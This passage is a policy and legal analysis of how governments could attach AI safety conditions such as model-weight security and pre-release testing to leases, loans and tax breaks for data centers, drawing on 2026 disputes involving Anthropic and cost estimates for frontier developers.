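Opponents of conditions often argue that the United States cannot risk delay while China is competing for the lead in AI. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag", and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a halt would slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs.

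These are serious objections to stopping all construction for an unknown period. They are much weaker against conditions on support, because a company can refuse the support and keep building. Some conditions would also cause less delay than others. For example, outside testers with no veto could run their tests at the same time as the developer's.

Competition with China is also the best argument for one condition, that developers secure their model weights. If Chinese intelligence services steal the weights of a leading American model, China gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it, and building the next data center faster does not undo the loss. Officials who care most about the race with China therefore have a reason to demand weight security in exchange for faster permits, even if they reject every other condition.

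## Legal limits on conditions

An official who wants to offer a company faster permits in exchange for securing its model weights needs a statute that allows the trade. The company's consent is not enough, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Even a condition that a statute allows can be invalid if it makes the company give up a constitutional right.

### What each statute allows

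Military leases give officials the most freedom to set conditions. Under § 2667, a military department may lease land on whatever terms its secretary thinks will promote the national defence or serve the public interest. Requiring a company to secure its model weights would promote the national defence, since a hostile state could use a stolen model. So would requiring tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. A requirement to share computing time with small firms would have to be justified as serving the public interest.

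The department must also hold a competition for the lease unless it finds that skipping one would serve the public interest, according to National Law Review. If it dropped an expensive duty after choosing a winner, a company that had not bid because of that duty would have grounds to complain. Some of the nine Army sites are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which may limit what state and local governments can regulate there. On those sites, a lease may be the only practical way to impose duties that concern the data center itself.

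The Energy Department can lease land at sites that it is closing or reconfiguring, on terms that promote national security or the public interest. Its loan guarantees are less flexible because they exist to finance energy projects. When the department guarantees a loan for a power plant, it could reasonably require the owner to secure the plant's controls. A duty to test its customers' AI models would have little to do with the programme's purpose. It would also fall on the wrong company, because the borrower at Three Mile Island is the plant's owner, Constellation, not its customer, Microsoft.

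Only Congress can set the terms of a tax break. The Treasury can write rules that explain a tax law, but it can't add a duty that the law doesn't contain. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The clean energy credits of 2022 show how Congress can attach conditions to a tax break. The basic investment credit covers 6% of a project's cost, but a large project gets 30% if the developer pays prevailing wages and trains apprentices. On a $1 billion project, meeting those conditions is worth $240 million to the developer. Congress could make part of the deduction for data center equipment depend on safety testing in the same way.

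### Conditions that affect speech

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could have refused them. Free speech is the right most likely to matter for AI developers, because testing and reporting duties make a company disclose information. Three Supreme Court cases about federal funding set the main limits.

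In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court reasoned that the government had only decided what its own programme would cover, since clinics could still offer these services through a separate programme with their own money.

In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that denied federal funding to universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools saw this as forced support for the military's policy on gay service members. The Court ruled unanimously against them, reasoning that Congress could have required this access directly and so could also make it a condition of funding. The statute governed what schools did and left them free to criticise the policy.

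In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), usually called AOSI, the Supreme Court by contrast struck down a funding condition. Congress funded groups that fight HIV abroad but required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court rejected this requirement because a group that had adopted the policy could not contradict it when spending its own money. The government may define the programme it funds, but it may not use the funding to control recipients' speech outside the programme.

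The Court admitted that this distinction is hard to apply, since officials can define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the government may prefer partners who share its aims, much as it would not hire a campaign's opponent to run it. His argument has some force for a small grant programme with a clear message, but much less for a data center lease, where the company's opinions do not affect how well it guards a building.

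| Condition | Likely to survive | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Safeguards wherever the developer keeps the weights | A ban on criticising the government's security rules |
| Pre-release testing | Access for testers, who report to the agency | A power to block models that express disfavoured opinions |
| Published safety reports | Test results for models that run at the site | A statement that the company shares the government's view of AI risk |

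Weight security is the legally safest of these conditions because it governs conduct rather than speech. Congress could order every developer to guard its weights, so under *FAIR* it could also require this as a condition of support. The limit in AOSI concerns speech, so it would not stop a lease from covering copies of the weights that the developer keeps elsewhere. Such a clause would still need the developer's agreement and a showing that it serves the purposes of § 2667.

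Testing requires a developer to reveal trade secrets, which are a form of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected that the government could disclose the test data it had submitted to register its products. The Court found no taking where the company knew when it submitted the data that the government might disclose them, because it received a valuable registration in return. A tenant that lets testers examine its models in return for federal land makes a similar exchange.

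A condition that lets the government stop a model's release is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, and judges are most suspicious of rules that block speech in advance. A clause that delays release if the model gives working instructions for a biological weapon would be much easier to defend than one that delays release for "harmful content".

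Requiring a company to publish reports raises the hardest speech questions because the company has to address the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it thought the law forced them to take positions on contested subjects. That law was a direct order, so a condition attached to support through a lease would start from a stronger position, but its wording would still matter. A list of tests, dates and scores is factual, while a duty to describe "the company's assessment of catastrophic risk" would make the company state an opinion. Limiting the report to models that run at the site would also keep it within the programme.

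### Conditions on building permits

Property owners have further protection when a government attaches conditions to permission to build. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a family replace a beach house only if the family let the public walk across its land. The commission had found that a bigger house would block the view of the beach, and the Supreme Court rejected the condition because it had no real connection to that harm. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the government must show, for the particular site, that a condition is roughly proportional to the project's impact.

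*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended these tests to demands for money instead of land, and to cases in which the owner refuses the condition and loses the permit. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee that a man paid to put a manufactured home on his land. The Court held that a fee is not exempt from the tests merely because a legislature set it, but left open how closely a standard fee must match each project.

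Suppose a data center would do $3 million of damage to a county's roads. The county could charge the developer about that much, but it could not demand 5% of the site's computing time for local researchers, because that time would not repair the roads and could be worth $131 million a year, as in the earlier example. A demand for $10 million to fund a national testing laboratory would probably fail for the same reasons.

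A duty to test models may not be subject to these rules, because they apply only when the government demands something it would otherwise have to pay for, such as land or money. An order to test a product is ordinary regulation, like a safety standard for cars. A state could therefore defend a permit condition that requires testing more easily than one that requires payment. A county would first have to show that state law lets it use zoning powers for this purpose, which would be difficult in most places.

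The same tests generally do not limit what a government asks for in return for money or its own land. A city that pays for a site can ask for computing time, because the company loses only the subsidy if it refuses. Community benefit agreements are less clear-cut. If a county signs one with a developer that needs a zoning change, the developer might later claim that the county extracted the promises unlawfully. A record linking each promise to an effect of the project would help the county's defence.

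### States as customers

States face an additional limit when federal law covers the same subject. Wisconsin once refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because it punished companies for conduct that Congress had left to a federal agency. The Court rejected the state's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers.

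The Court reached the opposite result in the 1993 *Boston Harbor* case. Massachusetts was carrying out a court-ordered clean-up of the harbour, which it expected to cost $6.1 billion, and required every contractor to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes. The Court allowed this because the state was acting as any private owner might to get one project finished on time. A state acting this way is a market participant, and federal labour law restricts it no more than it restricts a private buyer.

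A state that finances a data center could follow the Boston Harbor approach by requiring security and testing for the models that run there. If it refused all state business to any developer that had failed a safety test anywhere, its policy would look more like Wisconsin's. This difference matters little now because no federal statute covers frontier AI, but it could matter a great deal if Congress passes one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including some in California. A condition that a state set as a market participant could survive such a law, unless Congress extended the override to contracts.

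The same draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model but forbid every other agency from suspending its development, deployment or internal use. Read broadly, that ban would prevent the Army from enforcing a lease clause suspending AI work on a base.

The market-participant cases offer weak support for attaching conditions to a sales tax exemption for data centers. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court held that giving a tax exemption is not market participation. That case concerned discrimination against out-of-state customers, so it doesn't settle the question for AI rules, but it suggests that a testing requirement would be legally safer in a grant agreement than in a tax exemption.

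### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, uses federal money to discourage state AI laws. The Commerce Department must identify state AI laws it considers onerous. As far as federal law allows, it must also make states with such laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband programme, namely what remains after states have paid for building networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own grants.

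The order also calls for a bill that would override many state AI laws but leave in place state rules on data center infrastructure and states' own purchasing. The bill would therefore not override many of the conditions that states might attach to data centers, but the order does not guarantee the same exception when officials withhold broadband money.

A state that lost its funds could use arguments the Supreme Court has accepted before. *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981) requires Congress to state its conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the broadband programme in 2021. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) adds that a condition must relate to the purpose of the money. The condition in that case withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, and the Court saw a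 link to road safety.

According to the order, conflicting state AI laws threaten applications that depend on fast networks. The link between those laws and broadband is weaker than the link between drinking and driving, because a rural household can use broadband whatever its state requires of AI developers. The same rules would limit a president who wanted more regulation. An administration could not withhold broadband grants from states that did not require safety testing unless Congress had clearly authorized that condition.

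In the European Union, treaty rules control subsidies directly. A member state must generally notify the European Commission before it gives a company aid that could distort competition, and the Commission can order the company to repay unapproved aid with interest. These rules limit bidding wars like the one between East and West in the earlier example, and they give the Commission a chance to secure conditions. When it approved €5 billion of German aid for a chip factory in Dresden in 2024, the company had agreed to share unexpectedly high profits and to give small firms and universities access to production. A government could offer a safety duty in the same way, but it could not use aid to favour domestic suppliers in breach of the single market's rules.

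### When refusal brings a penalty

A government can make A, the best alternative in the acceptance rule, negative by threatening a company with something worse than losing the support. Two recent disputes tested how far the law allows this.

In April 2025 federal officials told Harvard to change how it governed itself, hired staff and admitted students, and to let an outsider audit the diversity of viewpoints on campus. Harvard refused, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the freeze violated the First Amendment. She also found that officials had skipped the steps that civil rights law requires before cutting off money over alleged discrimination. The government appealed. The demands had little to do with the research the grants paid for, whereas a lease clause on model testing would concern what happens at the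 leased site. An agency that froze a developer's unrelated grants until it agreed to testing would be much closer to the Harvard case.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began with a July 2025 contract worth up to $200 million to the company over two years. That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

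On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The department then formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the exclusions in two courts.

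Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Northern District of California, 2026). When the government ends a contract because of a contractor's speech, courts usually give it some leeway and weigh its needs as a customer against the contractor's rights. Lin found that this approach did not apply because the government had used its power as a sovereign. A customer that stops buying from a supplier can't also order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with that supplier on work unrelated to the military. She added that the government would have lost under the more lenient test too.

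Her evidence included the department's own risk memo, in which an official wrote that the danger had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the same official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that the department should have heard from Anthropic before acting. The memo claimed that the company could disable its models during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and the company could have corrected the memo's mistake at a hearing. Lin also held that the statute, § 3252 of Title 10, covers sabotage by an "adversary", which did not describe a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms.

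Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and considered its motive irrelevant.

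The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it found the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough for due process. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

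The two courts split partly because of the different statutes and partly because they disagreed about why the government acted. The department reasonably argued that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without penalty, and that it acted only when he refused its terms. Lin answered that the same restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the product.

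The two results are easier to reconcile because the measures differed in scope, and a broader penalty is harder to explain as a decision about what to buy. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the department's own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies.

The limit on penalties matters because a penalty can make a company accept a condition that costs far more than the contract is worth. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If refusing a condition meant a $2 billion penalty and the loss of a $100 million contract, a company would accept a condition costing almost $2.1 billion. Without the penalty, it would accept only a condition costing less than $100 million.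 A government could use such a threat to impose safety duties as easily as to remove safeguards, and a court that followed Lin would probably reject both. Neither court doubted that the department could choose another supplier, so an agency would have a strong legal position if it declined to lease land to a developer that does no safety testing.

The D.C. Circuit's reading creates a particular problem for safety conditions. A lease might require a developer to train its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a defence buyer might then treat that training as a supply-chain risk. This would not affect commercial models the government does not use, but it could make developers with defence customers reluctant to sign. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC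 v. United States Department of War*. Until a court changes the ruling, the department can enforce its exclusion, although National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) notes that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the other designation.

### Changing a signed contract

A government that signs a lease without safety duties may have to pay to add them later. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count the losses they took on as an asset called goodwill, which helped them meet capital requirements. Congress ended the practice in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions whose cases reached the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held that Congress was free to change the law but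 that the government owed damages for breaking its promises.

Suppose the Army signs a 25-year lease that fixes the tenant's duties, and three years later a new administration refuses to let the tenant operate until it accepts model testing. Under *Winstar*, the tenant could seek damages, which might be very large for a campus that cost tens of billions of dollars. A law requiring every frontier developer to test its models would carry much less risk of damages. Courts generally don't treat a law that applies to everyone as a breach of the government's contracts, unless the government clearly promised to protect the other party from it.

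The Army could avoid most of this problem by reserving the right to update the terms. A lease could require the tenant to follow the current version of a NIST security standard or any testing rule that Congress later enacts. Intel accepted a similar clause in its 2025 share agreement. The uncertainty would raise C for the tenant, so a lease might cap the yearly cost of new duties or let the tenant leave if that cost exceeded a set amount.

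*Winstar* would not stop the Army and its tenant from agreeing to delete a testing clause, much as the Commerce Department and Intel agreed to drop profit sharing. Congress could make such changes harder by requiring an agency to publish any proposed waiver and wait 60 days before signing it.

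## How much leverage public support gives over frontier developers

An Army lease could lawfully require a developer to secure its model weights and accept outside testing, but no developer has to sign one. The acceptance rule, C < V − A, gives a rough idea of who would. The estimates below are for a 1-gigawatt site and rest partly on invented figures. They suggest that an early grid connection could be worth enough to a developer to cover the cost of security and testing, but that hardly any support could make up for repeated delays to new models.

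### What support for a 1-gigawatt site is worth

A 1-gigawatt site would cost about $31 billion at the Saline Township campus's cost per megawatt. If $20 billion of that went on chips and other taxable equipment and the rest on buildings and power systems, Texas's exemption from its 6.25% sales tax would save the owner $1.25 billion, and more when it replaced the chips.

A federal guarantee that cut the interest rate by one percentage point on $20 billion of debt would save the borrower $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years if the borrower repaid no principal in that time.

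Getting power earlier is probably worth more than either. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site holds 500,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, they would bring in $1.1 billion a month, and about $73 million of that would pay for electricity. An owner with chips installed in a finished building therefore loses about $1 billion for each month it waits for a connection. An owner that learned of the delay early enough could order its chips later and lose less.

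Actual contracts are of a similar size. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its Colossus computing clusters, according to the investment site Inter Capital (2026). We can't convert this to a price per gigawatt without knowing how much of the clusters Anthropic uses.

Anthropic also pays extra to get capacity quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that it obtained $5 billion of computing in the third quarter of 2026 through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. If we assume a 50% premium for illustration, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion to avoid waiting. A developer that can rent a substitute at that premium loses only the premium when its own site is late. For a site of this size, that would be about $550 million a month instead of $1 billion.

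### What the conditions would cost

If strong weight security added 1% ($310 million) to the cost of the site and required 300 extra staff at $500,000 a year each, it would cost about $1.1 billion over five years. The developer would recover part of this because it has the most to lose from theft. The $10 million testing duty in the example of East and West would cost $50 million over the same period if it recurred every year.

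A delayed release could cost far more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $570 million. At that rate, a developer that delayed two major models a year by a month each would lose $5.7 billion over five years. The loss would be smaller if customers kept the same chips busy with older models.

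| Item | Value or cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Support: sales tax exemption | $1.25 billion |
| Support: credit one percentage point cheaper | $1 billion |
| Support: power three months earlier | $3 billion |
| Condition: strong weight security | $1.1 billion |
| Condition: outside testing without a veto | $0.05 billion |
| Condition: one-month delay to each of ten releases | $5.7 billion |

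The table gives V and C but not A. Because states bid against each other, a developer can usually get a similar tax exemption elsewhere, so V − A for the exemption may be close to zero. A government has more leverage when it offers a connection that no rival site can match.

### Three kinds of company

A hyperscaler that trains its own models and pays for its own buildings gains little from a federal guarantee, since lenders already charge it low rates. If the government can connect its site to power three months sooner than any alternative, the offer is worth $3 billion to the company. It should accept the security and testing conditions, which cost less than half of that. It would accept the monthly delays as well only if power came about seven months sooner. A company with many other sites can move urgent work to them, which lowers the value of an early connection.

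A developer that relies on borrowing might save three percentage points of interest on $20 billion of debt, or $3 billion over five years. Getting power three months earlier would raise the value of the offer to $6 billion. That would cover the combined cost of security, testing and a one-month delay to one release a year, which is about $4 billion. But the developer could end the loan's conditions by refinancing, much as the banks ended theirs in 2009 by repaying their bailout money.

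Developers do not fall neatly into these two groups. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion, so a loan guarantee would probably not influence it much. Meanwhile, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders, and SpaceX had agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Borrowing costs were also rising, which makes federal credit more valuable.

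A landlord that trains no models would borrow only for the $11 billion of buildings and power systems. A guarantee that cut its interest rate by one percentage point would save it $550 million over five years. At a yearly rent of 10% of the building cost, getting power three months earlier would bring in another $275 million. The landlord has no model weights to protect, but a tenant would demand lower rent for accepting the testing and security duties. The landlord's $825 million gain would easily cover $50 million for testing. It would not cover $1.1 billion for security unless the tenant, which also gains from earlier power, paid part of the cost. The government would have to negotiate that deal with both companies.

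On-site gas could reduce all these margins. At the $10 premium per megawatt-hour in the earlier example, a 1-gigawatt site would pay an extra $88 million a year, or about $440 million over five years. If gas turbines could start on the same day as the grid connection, a government could ask for conditions costing at most that amount in return for the connection. That would cover testing but not strong weight security.

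### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Support can also affect the race between developers, even if every recipient keeps its promises. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how a change in the price of computing power affects spending on safety. In their model, each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = b × (compute for performance)^β

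safety = a × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponents β and α measure how quickly extra compute improves performance and safety, while b and a measure how productive a company is at each. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

A company's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so a company with a performance of 3 against a rival's 1 wins 75% of the time. A safety score of 4 means odds of four to one against causing a disaster, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. The winner gets a prize if no disaster happens. Every company suffers a loss if one does, and all of them pay for their compute. The results are Nash equilibria found by computer, in which no company can do better by changing only its own choices.

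For identical companies, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1, and doubling a company's compute for both purposes multiplies its safety score by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). With θ at 2, a score of 4 falls to about 2.8, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80% to 74%. With θ at 0.5, the score rises to about 4.8 and the chance to 83%. A company could offset the fall by giving safety a larger share of its compute, but in the computed equilibria, competition kept companies from shifting enough compute to safety.

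The paper suggests that a strong trade-off between performance and safety is probably the more likely case. That would count against cheap compute for everyone, but the evidence on θ is limited. The paper cites work in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which doesn't settle how hard it will be to make much stronger systems safe.

A very large subsidy to a single company has a different effect. As its price of compute approaches zero, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can both win and be safe. Actual support is far smaller. A $1.25 billion exemption takes about 4% off the cost of a $31 billion site, and rivals can get similar exemptions. Even in the paper's examples of smaller subsidies, one company pays half what its competitor pays for compute.

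A moderate subsidy to the more careful company can reduce safety. Suppose one company expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival expects to lose. If the careful company gets cheaper compute, the rival cuts safety spending to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to offset the cut. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it has less need to cut safety spending, and the careful company still won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. In one modelled example, subsidising the less careful company is safer at every value of θ tested.

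The paper also measures care by how difficult a company believes safety to be. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and one company thinks safety is almost effortless, it is better to subsidise the company that takes safety seriously. If their beliefs are close, subsidising the other company can be better. If every competitor can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful company is better.

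These results rest on strong assumptions. Computing power is the only input, the companies choose once and at the same time, and they know each other's abilities and beliefs. No company can enter or leave the race. The prize has a fixed size, so a company gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning. The claims were tested at many combinations of values but not proved.

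The government in this model can change the price of compute but can't require the recipient to spend any of that compute on safety. The paper leaves such contracts to future research. Han and colleagues (2021) had earlier modelled subsidies that reward safe development and found that these reduce risk in some circumstances. Conditions might therefore reduce the risk of subsidising compute, if the government can check that companies comply.

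Later models do not settle whether Jensen and colleagues are right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) surveys several, including a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which companies choose once between speed and safety. Gan's own model has a single regulated lab and represents its rivals as a deadline, so it can't be used to test how competitors respond to a subsidy.

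The source of the compute matters when writing a duty to spend more of it on safety. The lab can take the compute from its customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from research on stronger models, which delays them. Gan compares how much each option reduces risk per unit of service that customers lose. In his baseline, taking compute from research is better if customers would use less than 63.5% of the lab's compute once the race is over. He notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from research is better even if customers could use all the compute that research later frees.

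Gan acknowledges that the numbers depend on judgements about catastrophic risk and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. A lease that required a company to use 10% of its compute for safety would need an inspector who could judge what the work was for. The company would also resist any version of this requirement that slowed its research, because that would delay its releases.

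### What moved developers in 2026

The US government influenced frontier developers three times in 2026 without offering them any support for data centers.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

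A US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards that kept users from Fable's hacking abilities. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified the company as Amazon, an Anthropic investor. Anthropic said the demonstration found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

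Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when an export could serve the military intelligence of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Officials use such private notices fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

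Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees its weights or code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A customer sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

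Anthropic made promises to get its models restored. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. These promises cover much of what the testing clause in Biden's order asked for, and officials obtained them in under three weeks. But the letter, as quoted, sets no test, deadline or penalty.

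The blogger thezvi estimates that Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included most of the suspension, and then rose only about 45% in the third. He links the slowdown to strong competition from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several of Anthropic's models, so it is unclear how much the suspension contributed. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again and could harm its reputation even if the government later withdrew them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

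A threat like this can outweigh an offer of support. At the 10% assumed above, suspending a developer's newest models costs $570 million a month, so a suspension of about five months would cost as much as getting power three months earlier is worth. The developer also can't decline a suspension, as it could a grid connection.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 without any such order. It had shown officials what the model could do, and on June 26 it announced that, at their request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepted extensive testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI also said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

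The request had no binding legal basis. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. According to PPC Land (2026), that draft proposed a 90-day review, which the final order cut to 30 days after industry objections. If a review delayed a release for its full length, the shorter period would lower the cost per model from about $1.7 billion to $570 million on the assumptions above. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, and it could reasonably have feared a similar letter if it refused.

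The White House Accord of September 29 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a statement of four commitments on internal controls and independent audits, which include monitoring what models can do and having a board committee review the company's progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The Accord is not based on a statute, and the companies received no stated benefit in return.

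On December 3, officials and the companies added deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to adopt minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Outsiders could check whether a company has hired an auditor, but would find it much harder to judge what the auditor is allowed to see. One advantage of the Accord over a lease is that all signatories accept the same duties at once, so none falls behind a rival that also signed. But a company that misses a deadline loses only some goodwill, unless officials use another power against it.

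Congress could give this kind of leverage a firmer legal basis. CNA reported that under a draft bill Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, a federal judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers would face fewer surprise suspensions, but officials could no longer extract promises quickly by threatening to suspend a model.

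### The threat to build abroad

A developer that dislikes American conditions could threaten to build its next site abroad. It would need chips there, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced ones. The 2025 licences for G42 and Humain allowed each company up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia chips, about 7% of the number in the 1-gigawatt example. Licences could become harder to get. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, after allegations that a Singapore data center company had helped supply restricted chips to China. A site in a closely allied country would probably face fewer obstacles.

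A developer that moved abroad would also need power. The EU plans gigafactories of 100 to 250 megawatts each, so a developer seeking a gigawatt there would need several sites or a much larger power connection than any planned gigafactory would have. Some Gulf states may be able to supply a gigawatt much sooner. But a three-month delay from moving abroad would cost the developer about $3 billion, nearly three times the estimated cost of security and testing, so a threat to leave over those two duties would not be very credible. Repeated release delays could cost $5.7 billion, which would make a threat to leave over them more credible.

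Training a model abroad also creates a security problem, because the developer has to rely on the host government and its police to help protect the weights. The Commerce Department would also have a stronger legal case for controlling the transfer of weights than it had for restricting access to Fable, because access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. In 2025 the department rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item, so it would need a new rule or another private notice.

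Developers can more easily move the computing that serves customers, since they can spread it across smaller sites. Conditions attached only to a building would no longer cover that work once it moved. If the conditions instead bind the developer and cover its models wherever they run, they would still apply after some of the work moved abroad.

### How much influence the support buys

The argument that public support gives governments real influence rests on scarcity. Developers are paying high prices to get computing power a few months sooner, and a government that can deliver a large connection early offers something they can't easily replace. Security and testing cost little by comparison. Developers also need new sites regularly, so a government that missed its chance with one project can ask again with the next. Anthropic's promises in June show that a frontier developer can agree to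 cooperate on future releases, though it did so under pressure.

The argument that public support gives little leverage over frontier developers rests on their scale and their alternatives to government money. Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A $1.25 billion tax exemption equals about 0.14% of that. Boeing turned down a government loan in 2020, and a company with $131 billion on hand can do the same. Many data center sites belong to landlords or cloud companies, which can't promise anything about a model without the developer's consent.

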